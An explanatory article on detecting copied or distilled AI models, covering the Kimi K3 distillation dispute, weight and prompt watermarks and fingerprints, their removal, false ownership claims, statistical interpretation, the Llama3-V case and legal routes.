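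Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, then withdrew it three days later because of a US export-control order and restored it on 1 July. More importantly, the short interval rules out building K3 from Fable's outputs, but not fine-tuning it on them at the end of training. Suppose Moonshot had 100,000 Fable replies of 5,000 tokens each. Even if all of K3's weights were used to process every token, one pass of fine-tuning would need about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which would take roughly six hours on 1,000 modern chips.

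Users' main evidence was that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. Berczi and Kim (2026), in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, tested this without a system prompt on 17 July. K3 said it was Claude in four of ten runs and Kimi in the other six, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. When they repeated the test on 20 July, K3 called itself Kimi every time, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 samples across four conditions. They suspect that Moonshot had changed how it served the model. If so, a company can remove this evidence within three days, and its absence from another model is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on Claude's outputs.

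A model's use of another model's name is weak evidence of distillation too, because models often get their own names wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt, and *Who do LLMs self identify as* mentions cases of Claude claiming to be Qwen or DeepSeek. The reasoning used against Moonshot would imply that Anthropic had distilled all three. The web contains many conversations with Claude and articles about it, so a model can learn the name even if its developer never queried Claude. A careful distiller could also replace the name throughout its training data, as a commenter on Berczi and Kim's post pointed out.

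Some replies attributed to K3 may also have come from Claude. According to The Tribune, Anthropic said in October that some queries to Kimi models had ended up at Claude. Replies from Claude would correctly name Claude regardless of what K3 had learned. Testing a downloaded copy of K3 would rule out this explanation.

Berczi and Kim also looked for deeper signs of Claude by telling each model "You are Claude" and observing whether its behaviour changed. These are some of the habits they counted in replies to scenarios that tempted the models to lie:

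| Share of replies containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | K3 | K3 told it is Claude | GLM 5.2 | GLM told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 48% | 28% | 69% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 61% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 92% | 54% | 93% |

K3 barely changed, and its punctuation was closer to GPT-5.2's than to Claude's. GLM, made by Z.AI, took on some of Claude's habits but also exaggerated some that Sonnet hardly shows, which looks more like a stereotype of Claude than a copy. Berczi and Kim chose the phrases by hand and call this analysis exploratory. They compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, not Fable 5, so the table is poor evidence about whether K3 learned from Fable.

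Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found a more specific trace. When he supplied the opening words of K3's reply, it sometimes completed them with the technical name, including the date, of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Real Claude models never use these names for themselves, according to Berczi and Kim's account of his work, so K3 may have learned them from software code or logs that mention Claude. Greenblatt also found that K3 expressed its values much as Claude does, but its hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's models. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville says Greenblatt concluded that K3 was trained on data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. That fits Anthropic's February allegation better than the White House's.

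People also disagree about how much any of this contributed to K3's abilities. According to Punto Informatico, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argues that distillation mostly transfers style. He says abilities like Fable's require reinforcement learning, which would be too slow and expensive to run through a rival's interface. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly helped but explains only part of the result. He attributes many of K3's gains to its size.

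The September advisory repeated that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but its passage on Moonshot gives no evidence. Moonshot had said it would publish K3's weights. With those weights and its own logs, Anthropic could test whether K3 assigns higher probability to the replies Anthropic sent to the suspected accounts than to new replies it never sent. A clear difference would be much stronger evidence than K3's answers about its own name.

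## Marks placed in a model before release

An owner who expects copying can plant a mark in a model before release and later look for it in a suspected copy. One method is to hide a number in the weights, and reading it requires white-box access. Another is to train the model to give a prearranged answer to a secret prompt, which the owner can often check through queries alone. Both marks are watermarks because they are added on purpose, but researchers often call secret prompts fingerprints. Liu and colleagues point out that the same mechanism goes by both names.

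### A bit string in the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the basic method. The owner chooses a message of T bits and draws a secret key, a matrix X of random numbers with one row per bit. To read bit j, the owner takes a list w of weights from the marked layer and computes the dot product sⱼ of w with row j of the key. The bit is 1 if sⱼ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise.

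To write the message, the owner adds a penalty to the training loss:

−λ Σ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−sⱼ)).

Here bⱼ is the desired bit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training pushes each sⱼ to the correct side of zero while the network learns its task. A large network has many good weight settings, so the two aims rarely conflict. Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into an image classifier, and its test error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the mark. When they instead edited the weights of a finished model, the mildest setting that got every bit right raised the error to 10.57%.

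The message must have fewer bits than w has weights, and w had 576 weights in the smallest layer tested. All 256 bits of the message survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65% of the layer's weights, and only two were wrong after 80% were removed. Writing a second 256-bit mark over the first corrupted 30.9% of the first mark's bits in the smallest layer and 0.4% in a layer with 2,304 usable weights. Even the worse result leaves about 177 correct bits, and an unmarked model would match that many by chance less than once in a billion tries.

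With a random key, each bit read from an unmarked model is a fair coin toss, whatever the model's weights are. The chance of matching a 64-bit mark exactly is therefore 1/2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Allowing up to six wrong bits, in case fine-tuning has damaged the mark, raises the chance to about 5 × 10⁻¹². These figures hold only if the owner fixed the key and the message before seeing the suspect model, because for any weights and any message, it is easy to find a key afterwards that produces a match.

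### Restoring the order before reading

The key assumes that every weight is still in its place. Uchida and colleagues average the weights over the layer's filters (an image network's hidden units), so the order of those filters doesn't matter. But reordering the previous layer's filters changes the order of the entries in w. Suppose w is (2, −1, 4) and someone swaps the last two entries:

| Row of the key | Result for (2, −1, 4) | Bit | Result for (2, 4, −1) | Bit |
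|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1) | 7 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| (−2, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | −3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The message changes from 100 to 001, although the network computes the same function. In *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) called the white-box marks of the time "uniformly fragile" to this kind of change and proposed putting the units back in order before reading the mark.

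*Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023, which appeared at AAAI 2024) tried several ways of restoring the order of a network's units. Ranking units by the size of their weights failed because some sizes differed by only about 0.00001, so rounding changed the ranking. A test input designed to give every unit a distinct output could place only 10% of the units after 1% more training. The method that worked matches units by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights, as in the tests for rearranged copies. It goes through the network layer by layer, because restoring one layer's order also restores the order of the next layer's inputs.

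De Sousa Trias and colleagues shuffled the units in the second-to-last layer of nine vision architectures, altered the models, and then tried to recover the original order. They recovered every unit's position after fine-tuning for up to 10% of the original training time. They also placed every unit in ResNet50 with 4-bit weights, even though the network's error had reached 99.9%. Their worst result was on the object detector YOLO-v5n, where removing 91% of the shuffled layer's weights barely hurt accuracy but they could place only 66% of the units. Restoring the order also made Uchida and colleagues' mark readable again.

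Cosine similarity ignores positive scaling, so matching units by it returns a rescaled unit to its correct position but leaves its weights rescaled. De Sousa Trias and colleagues add a check on the size of each unit's weights, which the owner could also use to find the scaling factor and undo it. The owner may also need to undo a rotation of a transformer's residual stream. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) bases its mark on the product of the query and key matrices, in which some changes cancel out, but it also restores the original order before reading the mark.

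Restoring the order of the units requires the original model, and an owner who can match thousands of units to it already has strong evidence of copying. The mark adds a message, such as the name of the customer who received that copy.

### A message in the arrangement itself

The order of the units can carry the message by itself. In the three-unit network from earlier, four of the six possible orders could stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The owner would give each customer a different order, then identify a leaked copy by finding which of the four arrangements of the original it most closely matches.

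Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, did this with Llama models. They prepared 256 arrangements for each part of the model, so each choice carries one byte. A 7-billion-weight model has 32 blocks, and choosing an order for the attention heads and another for the hidden units in each block gives 64 bytes. They also used changes to the normalisation gains and rotations of the queries and keys that rotary encoding permits:

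| What carries the message | Bytes | Next tokens that changed | Bytes recovered after fine-tuning | Bytes recovered after 3-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of heads and hidden units | 64 | 0.20% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotations of queries and keys | 32 | 0.18% | 100% | 100% |
| Gains | 64 | 0.24% | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 160 | 1.77% | 100% | 99.4% |

Rounding causes the changed tokens. The fine-tuning result is from a single model, but it fits the earlier finding that further training tends not to rearrange weights. Reordering the 7-billion-weight model took 3.5 seconds and needed no graphics card.

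An owner does not need to recover the whole message, because an unrelated byte has only a 1/256 chance of matching. The chance that eight or more of the 64 bytes in one customer's identifier would match by accident is about two in ten billion. If the owner checks 100 customers, the chance of at least one such false match is about two in a hundred million.

Anyone can rearrange the model again as easily as the owner did. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method can erase the message this way, and that the owner could then recognise the model as a copy but not tell who leaked it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) lists the same limitation. The method in *Find the Lady* would not help, because returning the units to their original order removes any message the order held. A missing message does not imply bad intent, because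 a customer who shuffles a downloaded model to disable hidden malware, as *NeuPerm* recommends, would also erase it.

### Secret prompts with chosen answers

A mark that is a trained behaviour survives any rearrangement of the weights that leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but further training can remove it. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to answer ten secret prompts, made of jumbled characters, with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set also includes five ordinary examples for each secret prompt, to protect the model's normal behaviour. Training a model with 13 billion weights this way takes under a minute on one graphics card.

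How well the mark survives fine-tuning depends on how the owner trains it. Updating all the weights on the simplest prompts damaged general performance, and after users fine-tuned the models, ten of the eleven gave the secret answer to only 32% to 44% of the prompts. When the owner instead wrapped each prompt in a dialogue and trained only on the answer, 11 of 12 fine-tuned models, each a different combination of model and fine-tuning data, still gave the secret answer to every prompt, and the other did so for 75%. But one fine-tuned version of Llama 2-13B also gave the secret answer to 36% of prompts that only resembled the real ones, which makes the secret easier to discover by accident.

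A third variant trains the embedding matrix together with a small adapter that the owner keeps private. It scored 100% on all eleven models with little loss of performance. To check a suspect, the owner combines the suspect's embedding with the adapter and the owner's own copy of the remaining weights. The check requires white-box access and tests only whether the embedding came from the marked model. A new tokenizer could defeat it, and so could a rotation of the residual stream, unless the owner undid the rotation first.

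In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) reran instructional fingerprinting and got mixed results. After fine-tuning on any of three datasets, the marked Llama 2 and Llama 3 models answered none of the secret prompts, while Mistral still answered 75% to 100%. The losses were unexpected, because the fine-tuning was shorter and changed fewer weights than in the original experiments. An owner should test a mark on the specific model before relying on it.

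### Thousands of secret prompts

An owner with only ten prompts will soon run out if proving a case means revealing them, since other hosts can then block them. An owner who wants to trace leaks also needs different prompts for each customer. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 such prompts into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in benchmark scores.

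They use ordinary English prompts and choose answers that are plausible but uncommon. The original model ranks the possible next tokens, and the method skips the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 80%. It then picks one of the next three at random. If the probabilities are 50%, 25%, 10%, 5%, 4% and 2%, the first three add up to 85%, so the answer is one of the last three. The model needs less retraining to learn such an answer than to learn a random word. To limit the damage further, the researchers mix in text from the original model and, after each training step, move the weights three-quarters of the way back towards their original values. With 1,024 prompts, they found:

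| Secret answers | Protection against damage | Benchmark score | Prompts that survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The protection makes the model better and the mark weaker. With 8,192 prompts, over 60% survived fine-tuning, which still leaves the owner almost 5,000.

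More prompts also make false matches less likely. Because the owner picks each answer at random from k candidates, an independent model gives that answer with a probability of at most 1/k on average. If the owner claims a model that gives more than m of M secret answers, the false-positive rate is at most

exp(−2(m − M/k)²/M).

With k = 3 and a threshold of 60%, this bound is 0.24 for 10 prompts but less than one in a million for 100.

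Customers who compare their copies could notice where the answers differ. The researchers therefore assign each prompt to a random subset of the copies, so that colluding customers still have some prompts in common. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, about 500 prompts per copy were enough to identify at least one of the three almost every time. The number of prompts required rises steeply with the size of the group, but running several models for every query also becomes expensive for the group.

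### Looking for memorised text

With EverTracer, the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news texts and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them, so no special answer is needed. A model tends to give a memorised text a higher probability than slightly reworded versions of it. For each text, the owner subtracts the average log-probability of the reworded versions from that of the original. (The paper prints this subtraction the other way round, which would give memorised texts the lowest scores.) The owner then calculates the same difference for a reference model trained on similar texts and subtracts it to get the text's score. For example, if the suspect's log-probabilities are −40 for the original and −52 on average for the reworded versions, the difference is 12. If the reference model's are −60 and −63, its difference is 3, and the text scores 9.

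Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of unseen texts from the same collection exceed it. Before any changes to the marked models, 97% to 100% of the planted texts exceeded it. After fine-tuning, at least 82% of the texts from XSum, a set of news articles, were still detectable in 11 of 12 cases, but only 15% were in Mistral fine-tuned on one dataset. Even 15 of 100 is informative, because it would happen about once in 7,000 tries if each text had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Fewer texts from another news collection remained detectable after fine-tuning, and planting them reduced the model's general performance more. However, these texts remained detectable in merges to which the marked model contributed as little as 10%. Pruning left between 13% and 72% of them detectable, depending on the method.

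The check needs the suspect model's token probabilities, so it is not fully black-box. As with other membership tests, the owner should choose the planted and unseen texts at random from the same collection.

### Marking a finished vision model

All of these behavioural marks need some training. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues instead write the mark directly into a finished model's weights in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (ICCV 2025). They replace a little-used unit with a detector whose weights point in a random direction. In a layer with many dimensions, ordinary images hardly ever produce activations close to that direction, so they rarely trigger the detector. The owner then searches for an artificial image that does. The next layer can turn the detector's signal into a chosen wrong classification, so the owner can check for the mark by querying the model.

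In Sutton and colleagues' staining tests, no ordinary image activated the detector as strongly as the trigger image did. They also prove a bound on the rate of such false alarms, but even with none in 50,000 independent images, it guarantees only that the rate is below about 1%. The bound applies to ordinary images in the marked model, whereas an ownership dispute depends on how unmarked models respond to the trigger. Sutton and colleagues admit that because these marks are so easy to add, they are easy to forge.

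### Removal and the defenders' replies

Most studies of secret prompts test whether they still work after ordinary fine-tuning, merging or changes to the prompt. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) instead studied a host that has the weights, knows how the marking method works and tries to avoid detection. They tested ten methods. The host made verification fail for every secret prompt in eight of them, for 94% of prompts in another and for 65% in the last, while keeping the model useful. One of the eight methods scales to 24,576 prompts, so using many prompts is not enough to prevent this. Much of the interference happens while the host is serving the model, so an owner who obtained the weights and ran them independently could avoid that part.

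*iSeal* (2025) criticises marks that exist only in the weights, because someone with full access can remove them. It also warns that once an owner reveals a secret prompt in one dispute, others can train a copy to forget it before the next one. It proposes keeping part of the secret outside the model, as instructional fingerprinting does with its private adapter. Owners can also hold some prompts in reserve, use prompts that resemble normal questions and accept answers that don't match word for word.

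### Choosing between a planted mark and an existing fingerprint

Nobody can add a mark to copies that other people have already downloaded. For those, the examiner has to rely on features the model already has, such as its weights, its mistakes or traces of its training order.

| Evidence | Preparation before release | Access to the suspect | After an exact rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit string in the weights | Extra penalty during training | Weights | Readable if the owner undoes the change |
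| Message in the arrangement | Seconds of computing for each copy | Weights | Can be lost |
| Secret prompts | Brief training | Usually queries | Unchanged |
| Memorised texts | Brief training and a reference model | Token probabilities | Unchanged |
| Existing features of the weights | None | Weights | Detectable with a suitable test |
| Existing behaviour | None | Queries | Unchanged |

One of the original arguments for planting marks is now weaker. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* argued that comparing weights directly was not feasible, but Zhu and colleagues' tests can identify even Llemma without a planted mark. The owner of a model with public weights may therefore gain little from a mark that only shows ownership.

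Marks are more useful when the weights stay hidden behind an interface, or when the owner needs to know which copy leaked. Miqu-70B is an example of the second. According to Nasery, Contente and colleagues, Mistral had shared it privately under early access before it leaked. If each early-access customer had received a different arrangement of the weights, Mistral could have identified whose copy had leaked, unless someone had reordered the units first.

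## Deciding whether the evidence shows copying

The examiner has to decide what a test score proves. "They copied our model" could mean that the suspect's weights began as the source's, that both models began as the same public model, or that the suspect trained on the source's outputs. Before seeing any results, the examiner should write down one claim that evidence could contradict, such as "the suspect's feed-forward layers began as those of version 2 of the source", and fix the tests, layers, prompts and thresholds. An examiner who runs five tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and reports only the most suspicious result has up to a 5% chance of accusing an unrelated model.

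Setting a threshold requires both related and unrelated controls. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a judge who hears accusations of copying should set one threshold for all claims before receiving any. For one watermark on image classifiers, the highest score among unrelated models was 10% and the lowest among copies was 48%. A threshold of 10% would catch nearly every copy but might wrongly flag an unusual independent model, while at 48% a thief could avoid detection by altering the copy slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the average of the two, 29%, the most sensible choice. Related controls are also needed to interpret a negative result, which is not evidence of independence if the test also misses known descendants.

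### What a positive result is worth

The chance that a flagged model is really derived depends on how common derived models were among the suspects. In Zhang and colleagues' main benchmark, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. If those rates held for 10,000 suspects, the results would be:

| Share of suspects that are derived | Derived models flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is derived |
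|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4,390 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 439 | 95 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 9 | About 100 | 8% |

A positive result multiplies the prior odds of descent by 87.8. Those odds are very low if the examiner is scanning a model-sharing site at random, and higher if the examiner already knows that the suspect's developers had access to the source. The same score can therefore justify a finding of copying in the second case but only a closer look in the first.

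The rates are uncertain, because six false alarms among 672 pairs don't rule out a true rate of 1.9%. At that rate, the 82% in the table would fall to about 71%. A negative result divides the odds of copying by about eight, but only if, as Zhang and colleagues assume, nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. A negative result is therefore weakest as evidence when the developer has a reason to hide copying.

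If a second test had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, two positive results would raise the 8% to about 89%. Two behavioural tests are unlikely to have independent errors, because similar training data can cause errors in both. A weight comparison, a behavioural test and a dated document usually fail for different reasons, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement between two sets of prompts.

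### Searching through many candidates

False alarms also accumulate when an examiner compares one suspect model with many possible sources. With 100 unrelated sources and a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, that chance can be lower, but the average number of false alarms is still one.

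Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below that rate, even if the errors are related. For a 1% rate and 100 possible sources, the limit for each source is 0.01/100 = 0.0001. Weight tests that give p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ meet this limit easily. Most behavioural tests can't be shown to meet it, because a few hundred pairs of unrelated models are too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000.

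Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried Nikolić and colleagues' next-token test on 160 descendants of 16 base models in *Witness Overlap*. The reported precision and recall correspond to 146 of the 160 true pairs detected and one false alarm among 2,400 wrong pairings. Precision was 99.3% in this sample, where one pair in 16 was genuine. If only one in 1,000 were genuine, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 69%.

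The provenance sets that Qiu and colleagues propose come with a guarantee that limits the chance of missing a true ancestor. The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of including a model that isn't an ancestor, so the sets don't solve this problem.

### Which model came first

Most similarity scores stay the same when you swap the two models, so they cannot show which one is the original. Release dates often can, but a model can leak before its release, and a company can publish an old model late.

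If the examiner has the weights of a third related model, they can be used to tell which of the two disputed models is the parent. Suppose a parent has weights (0, 0) and its two children, trained separately, have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the children are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other child is (−1, 1). The cosine between these is 0.71, because both include reversing the first child's training. The examiner therefore computes the cosine between the directions from each disputed model to the other two models, and takes the disputed model with the lower value as the parent.

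Li and colleagues found that this rule was right for 95.3% of parent–child pairs in 16 families of language models. It can fail if the child changed much less than the third model did and in a similar direction. It was less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings, averaging 82.4% accuracy across the two kinds of pair. The parentage labels came from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so some may be wrong. The calculation subtracts weights position by position, so an examiner must first undo any rearrangement.

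An older method, from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), needs no third model to determine which of two models came from the other. It uses kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are among the weights, which tends to move in one direction during a given stage of training. The examiner has to know which stage separates the two models, because kurtosis may rise in one stage and fall in another.

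Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, look for the direction without reading any weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and the model's own descendants inherit much of the increase. Consider the average log-probability per token that three models give to two sets of training examples:

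| Model | Medical examples | Legal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| A | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.4 | −1.5 |

The simplest explanation is that someone fine-tuned the base model on medicine to make A, then fine-tuned A on law to make B. If B had come first, someone would have had to make A by removing everything B had learned about law while keeping everything B had learned about medicine.

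The method scores every possible parent for every model, then chooses the tree with the highest total. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the examiner had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in the seven-model trees. Ogawa and colleagues assume that the examiner knows all the fine-tuning tasks and has every model in the tree, but both assumptions could easily fail in a real dispute.

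### A shared public ancestor

Two companies can each fine-tune the same public model without seeing each other's work. Zhu and colleagues' tests would correctly indicate that the two resulting models are not independent, even though neither company copied the other. An owner whose model is itself a fine-tune therefore has to show that the suspect model contains changes the owner made.

As with a merge, the examiner can subtract the public ancestor's weights from those of both models and compare the results. Li and colleagues found that separate fine-tunes of one ancestor usually changed its weights in nearly unrelated directions, so strong agreement between the changes would be suspicious. Similar training data might also produce some agreement, so the baseline should be the agreement among other fine-tunes of the same ancestor, preferably for the same task.

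Even if the suspect model is proven to descend from the owner's, the copying may have been permitted. Many licences allow others to modify and republish a model on certain conditions, so the examiner has to establish which version the suspect's developer used and which terms applied to it. Ogawa and colleagues point out that checking compliance can involve indirect descendants as well as direct copies. A developer might have followed the licence of the model it downloaded without knowing that someone earlier in the chain had removed the original terms.

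### Hashes and training records

An owner can prepare for a dispute by depositing a hash of the model file with a trusted timestamping service. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, and a different file would have a different hash, so nobody can substitute one later without being detected. In a dispute, the owner gives the file to the judge, who checks it against the dated hash, and the examiner compares the file with the suspect model. This also works if someone has fine-tuned the copy, because the suspect model's weights don't have to match the hash.

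Planted marks need the same protection. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) hide a message in a model's answers to questions with two plausible answers. A secret key determines which answer to each question counts as 1 and which as 0. Someone who chose the key after seeing an unmarked model answer "tea", "red" and "north" could count "tea" and "north" as 1 and "red" as 0, then claim that the model contains the message 101. To prevent this, the paper requires the owner to deposit a hash of the message and key before releasing the model.

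A deposit shows that someone had a file on a certain date, but not that they made it. A thief could deposit a stolen model, and someone who downloads a model could add their own mark to it. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) acknowledges that people could plant marks to support false claims, and lists training-data records, computing logs and electricity bills as further evidence of ownership. Intermediate checkpoints are especially useful because someone who stole only the finished weights doesn't have them.

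Proof-of-learning, a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, turns checkpoints into a formal proof. The developer saves intermediate models along with the data used between them, and a judge repeats the training from one to the next to see whether the results agree. Liu and colleagues describe three weaknesses:

- The proof covers one exact model, so it doesn't by itself deal with a copy that someone has changed slightly.
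- Its designers did not claim that it would stop a cheat willing to spend as much as the original training cost.
- Later researchers showed that a false proof can cost less than the original training.

Training records are still valuable, but a judge should check them against other evidence, such as purchase records and messages from the time.

### False claims of ownership

An accuser can also be dishonest. Liu and colleagues studied methods that identify a model by its outputs on a secret set of inputs, and showed how an accuser could choose inputs that many independent models would get wrong in the same way. They used images with small changes that cause one classifier, and often others, to misclassify them. The accuser can prepare these images before the suspect model exists, so a dated deposit doesn't rule out this deception.

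In one experiment, 94.3% of a fraudulent set worked on an independently trained classifier with a different architecture and different training images, above the ownership test's threshold of 29%. Another set scored 68.4% against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, above a threshold of 42.4%. All six methods tested accepted false claims at the middle threshold. The experiments involved image classifiers, so the success rates don't carry over directly to language models.

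*FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three fingerprinting methods. After these attacks, independent models appeared about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. The paper proposes fingerprints with a prescribed target as a defence.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and test them with the accuser's inputs. If the test also labels those models as stolen, the judge should reject the claim. An accuser who files many claims could learn how the judge's models behave, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. As another safeguard, the judge could create the inputs. The judge can do this after a dispute arises if the test uses an existing fingerprint, but has to take part before the model's release if it uses a planted mark.

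*iSeal* also lets the judge control the questions. It notes that anyone with a model's weights can extract its existing fingerprint and claim to own the model. Fingerprints can show that two files are related, but the claimant must separately prove which one is theirs.

Weight comparisons have a similar problem. An accuser could download the suspect's published weights, alter them and present the result as an older model. The p-value would correctly indicate that the two models are related, but the accuser's model would be the copy. A hash of the accuser's weights deposited before the suspect's release would rule this out, as would genuine checkpoints from before that date.

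### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

The Llama3-V case in 2024 combined several kinds of evidence. According to Global Times, a Stanford University team announced the model on 29 May and claimed that it rivalled GPT-4V despite costing less than $500 to train. Users then noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an image-and-text model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

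The accusation and the MiniCPM team's findings appear in a public discussion on Hugging Face. After renaming the parameters, the team found that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly with MiniCPM's code and configuration file. This showed that the architectures matched, but a separately trained model built with borrowed code could also have passed that check.

The behavioural evidence was much stronger. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read characters from ancient bamboo strips, using images it had scanned and labelled itself. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports ModelBest's statement that the data had taken months to prepare and had never been public. On 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time. The other models built on Llama 3 never gave the same answer as either model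 or as one another, so a shared Llama 3 base could not explain the result.

Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, with 182 in common. If all the figures describe the same 1,000 images, both models were right on 752. Their answers matched on about 870, so roughly 118 were identical wrong answers. Independent models would not normally choose the same wrong character so often, even on difficult images. Training on MiniCPM's outputs is also an unlikely explanation, because the Llama3-V team would have needed suitable images to obtain those outputs.

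The MiniCPM team also added noise to its own weights, and the resulting model scored almost exactly the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo test. The team suggested that Llama3-V might have been made the same way. Directly comparing the two models' weights would have been a better test, and the team let others do this by putting a copy of Llama3-V online after its original page disappeared.

Llama3-V's tokenizer also suggested copying, because it included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. According to the user who raised the complaint, the Llama3-V team said the tokenizer came from the earlier MiniCPM-V 2. But MiniCPM-V 2 had a different tokenizer and came out before Llama 3, while the disputed tokenizer was Llama 3's with a few additions.

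Inside Higher Ed reports that two of the Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised on 3 June. Their statement, quoted by Global Times, apologised to MiniCPM's authors for failing to do "the full diligence to verify" that the work was new. They did not explain how the weights had been produced, so the apology supports the finding but does not replace the technical evidence. The accusations against Solar Open and Pangu relied far more heavily on a single statistic.

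### Examining secret weights

Companies that keep their weights secret will rarely hand them to a rival. A neutral examiner could instead receive both models under a confidentiality agreement, run the tests on an isolated computer and report only the results. The two sides would agree beforehand on the code, controls and thresholds, and on how much detail the report could include, because a list of matching layers reveals something about both architectures.

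The examiner would first have to check that each company had supplied the right file. The source model's file can be checked against a deposited hash. To check the suspect model, the examiner could send new prompts to the public service and compare its replies with those of the submitted model under the same settings. Small differences from rounding would be normal, but persistent disagreement would suggest that the company had supplied a different model. If the service had changed since the accusation, the examiner would need the archived version and replies saved at the time.

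Zhu and colleagues' file-order test suits this arrangement because the examiner needs to trust only one company's account of its training. The examiner should also run the two-matching test, since a company that expected an examination could have rearranged its weights.

A zero-knowledge proof could reduce the need for a trusted examiner by showing that a company ran an agreed comparison on the weights it had committed to, without revealing those weights. It would not show how the company had obtained them. Liu and colleagues think that proofs covering the whole training process would take far too much computation.

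### What a finding can support in law

In a licence dispute, technical evidence can show that the suspect model came from the licensed one. The claimant still has to show that the licence applied and that the developer broke its terms. If the suspect only learned from the licensed model's outputs, the question is instead whether the developer had agreed to terms that prohibited such training.

A trade-secret claim suits stolen private weights better than published ones. The information must be secret, and under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act the claimant must show that the other party improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* reports that a court dismissed xAI's claim against OpenAI in June 2026, after finding that xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received information from a job candidate. The case ended before anyone had to show whether that information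 had affected a model.

Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that proving that a trade secret was used may require the defendant's weights, data and development history, which a claimant usually cannot get before the disclosure stage of a lawsuit. Behavioural evidence can help a case reach that stage. In a 2015 software dispute, a court let Autodesk's claim proceed because the company alleged that a rival's products had the same quirks and bugs as its own. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a court gave weight to expert evidence that nobody could have independently developed the rival's technology in ten weeks. Shared wrong answers and an implausibly short training history could serve as similar evidence in a dispute about models.

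Copyright in weights is less certain and may differ between countries. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, in a dispute over a model that turns faces into cartoons. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair-competition law, not copyright law. The court found that rival company Yiruike's model was nearly identical to Douyin's in its architecture and in the data of its convolutional layers, which process images.

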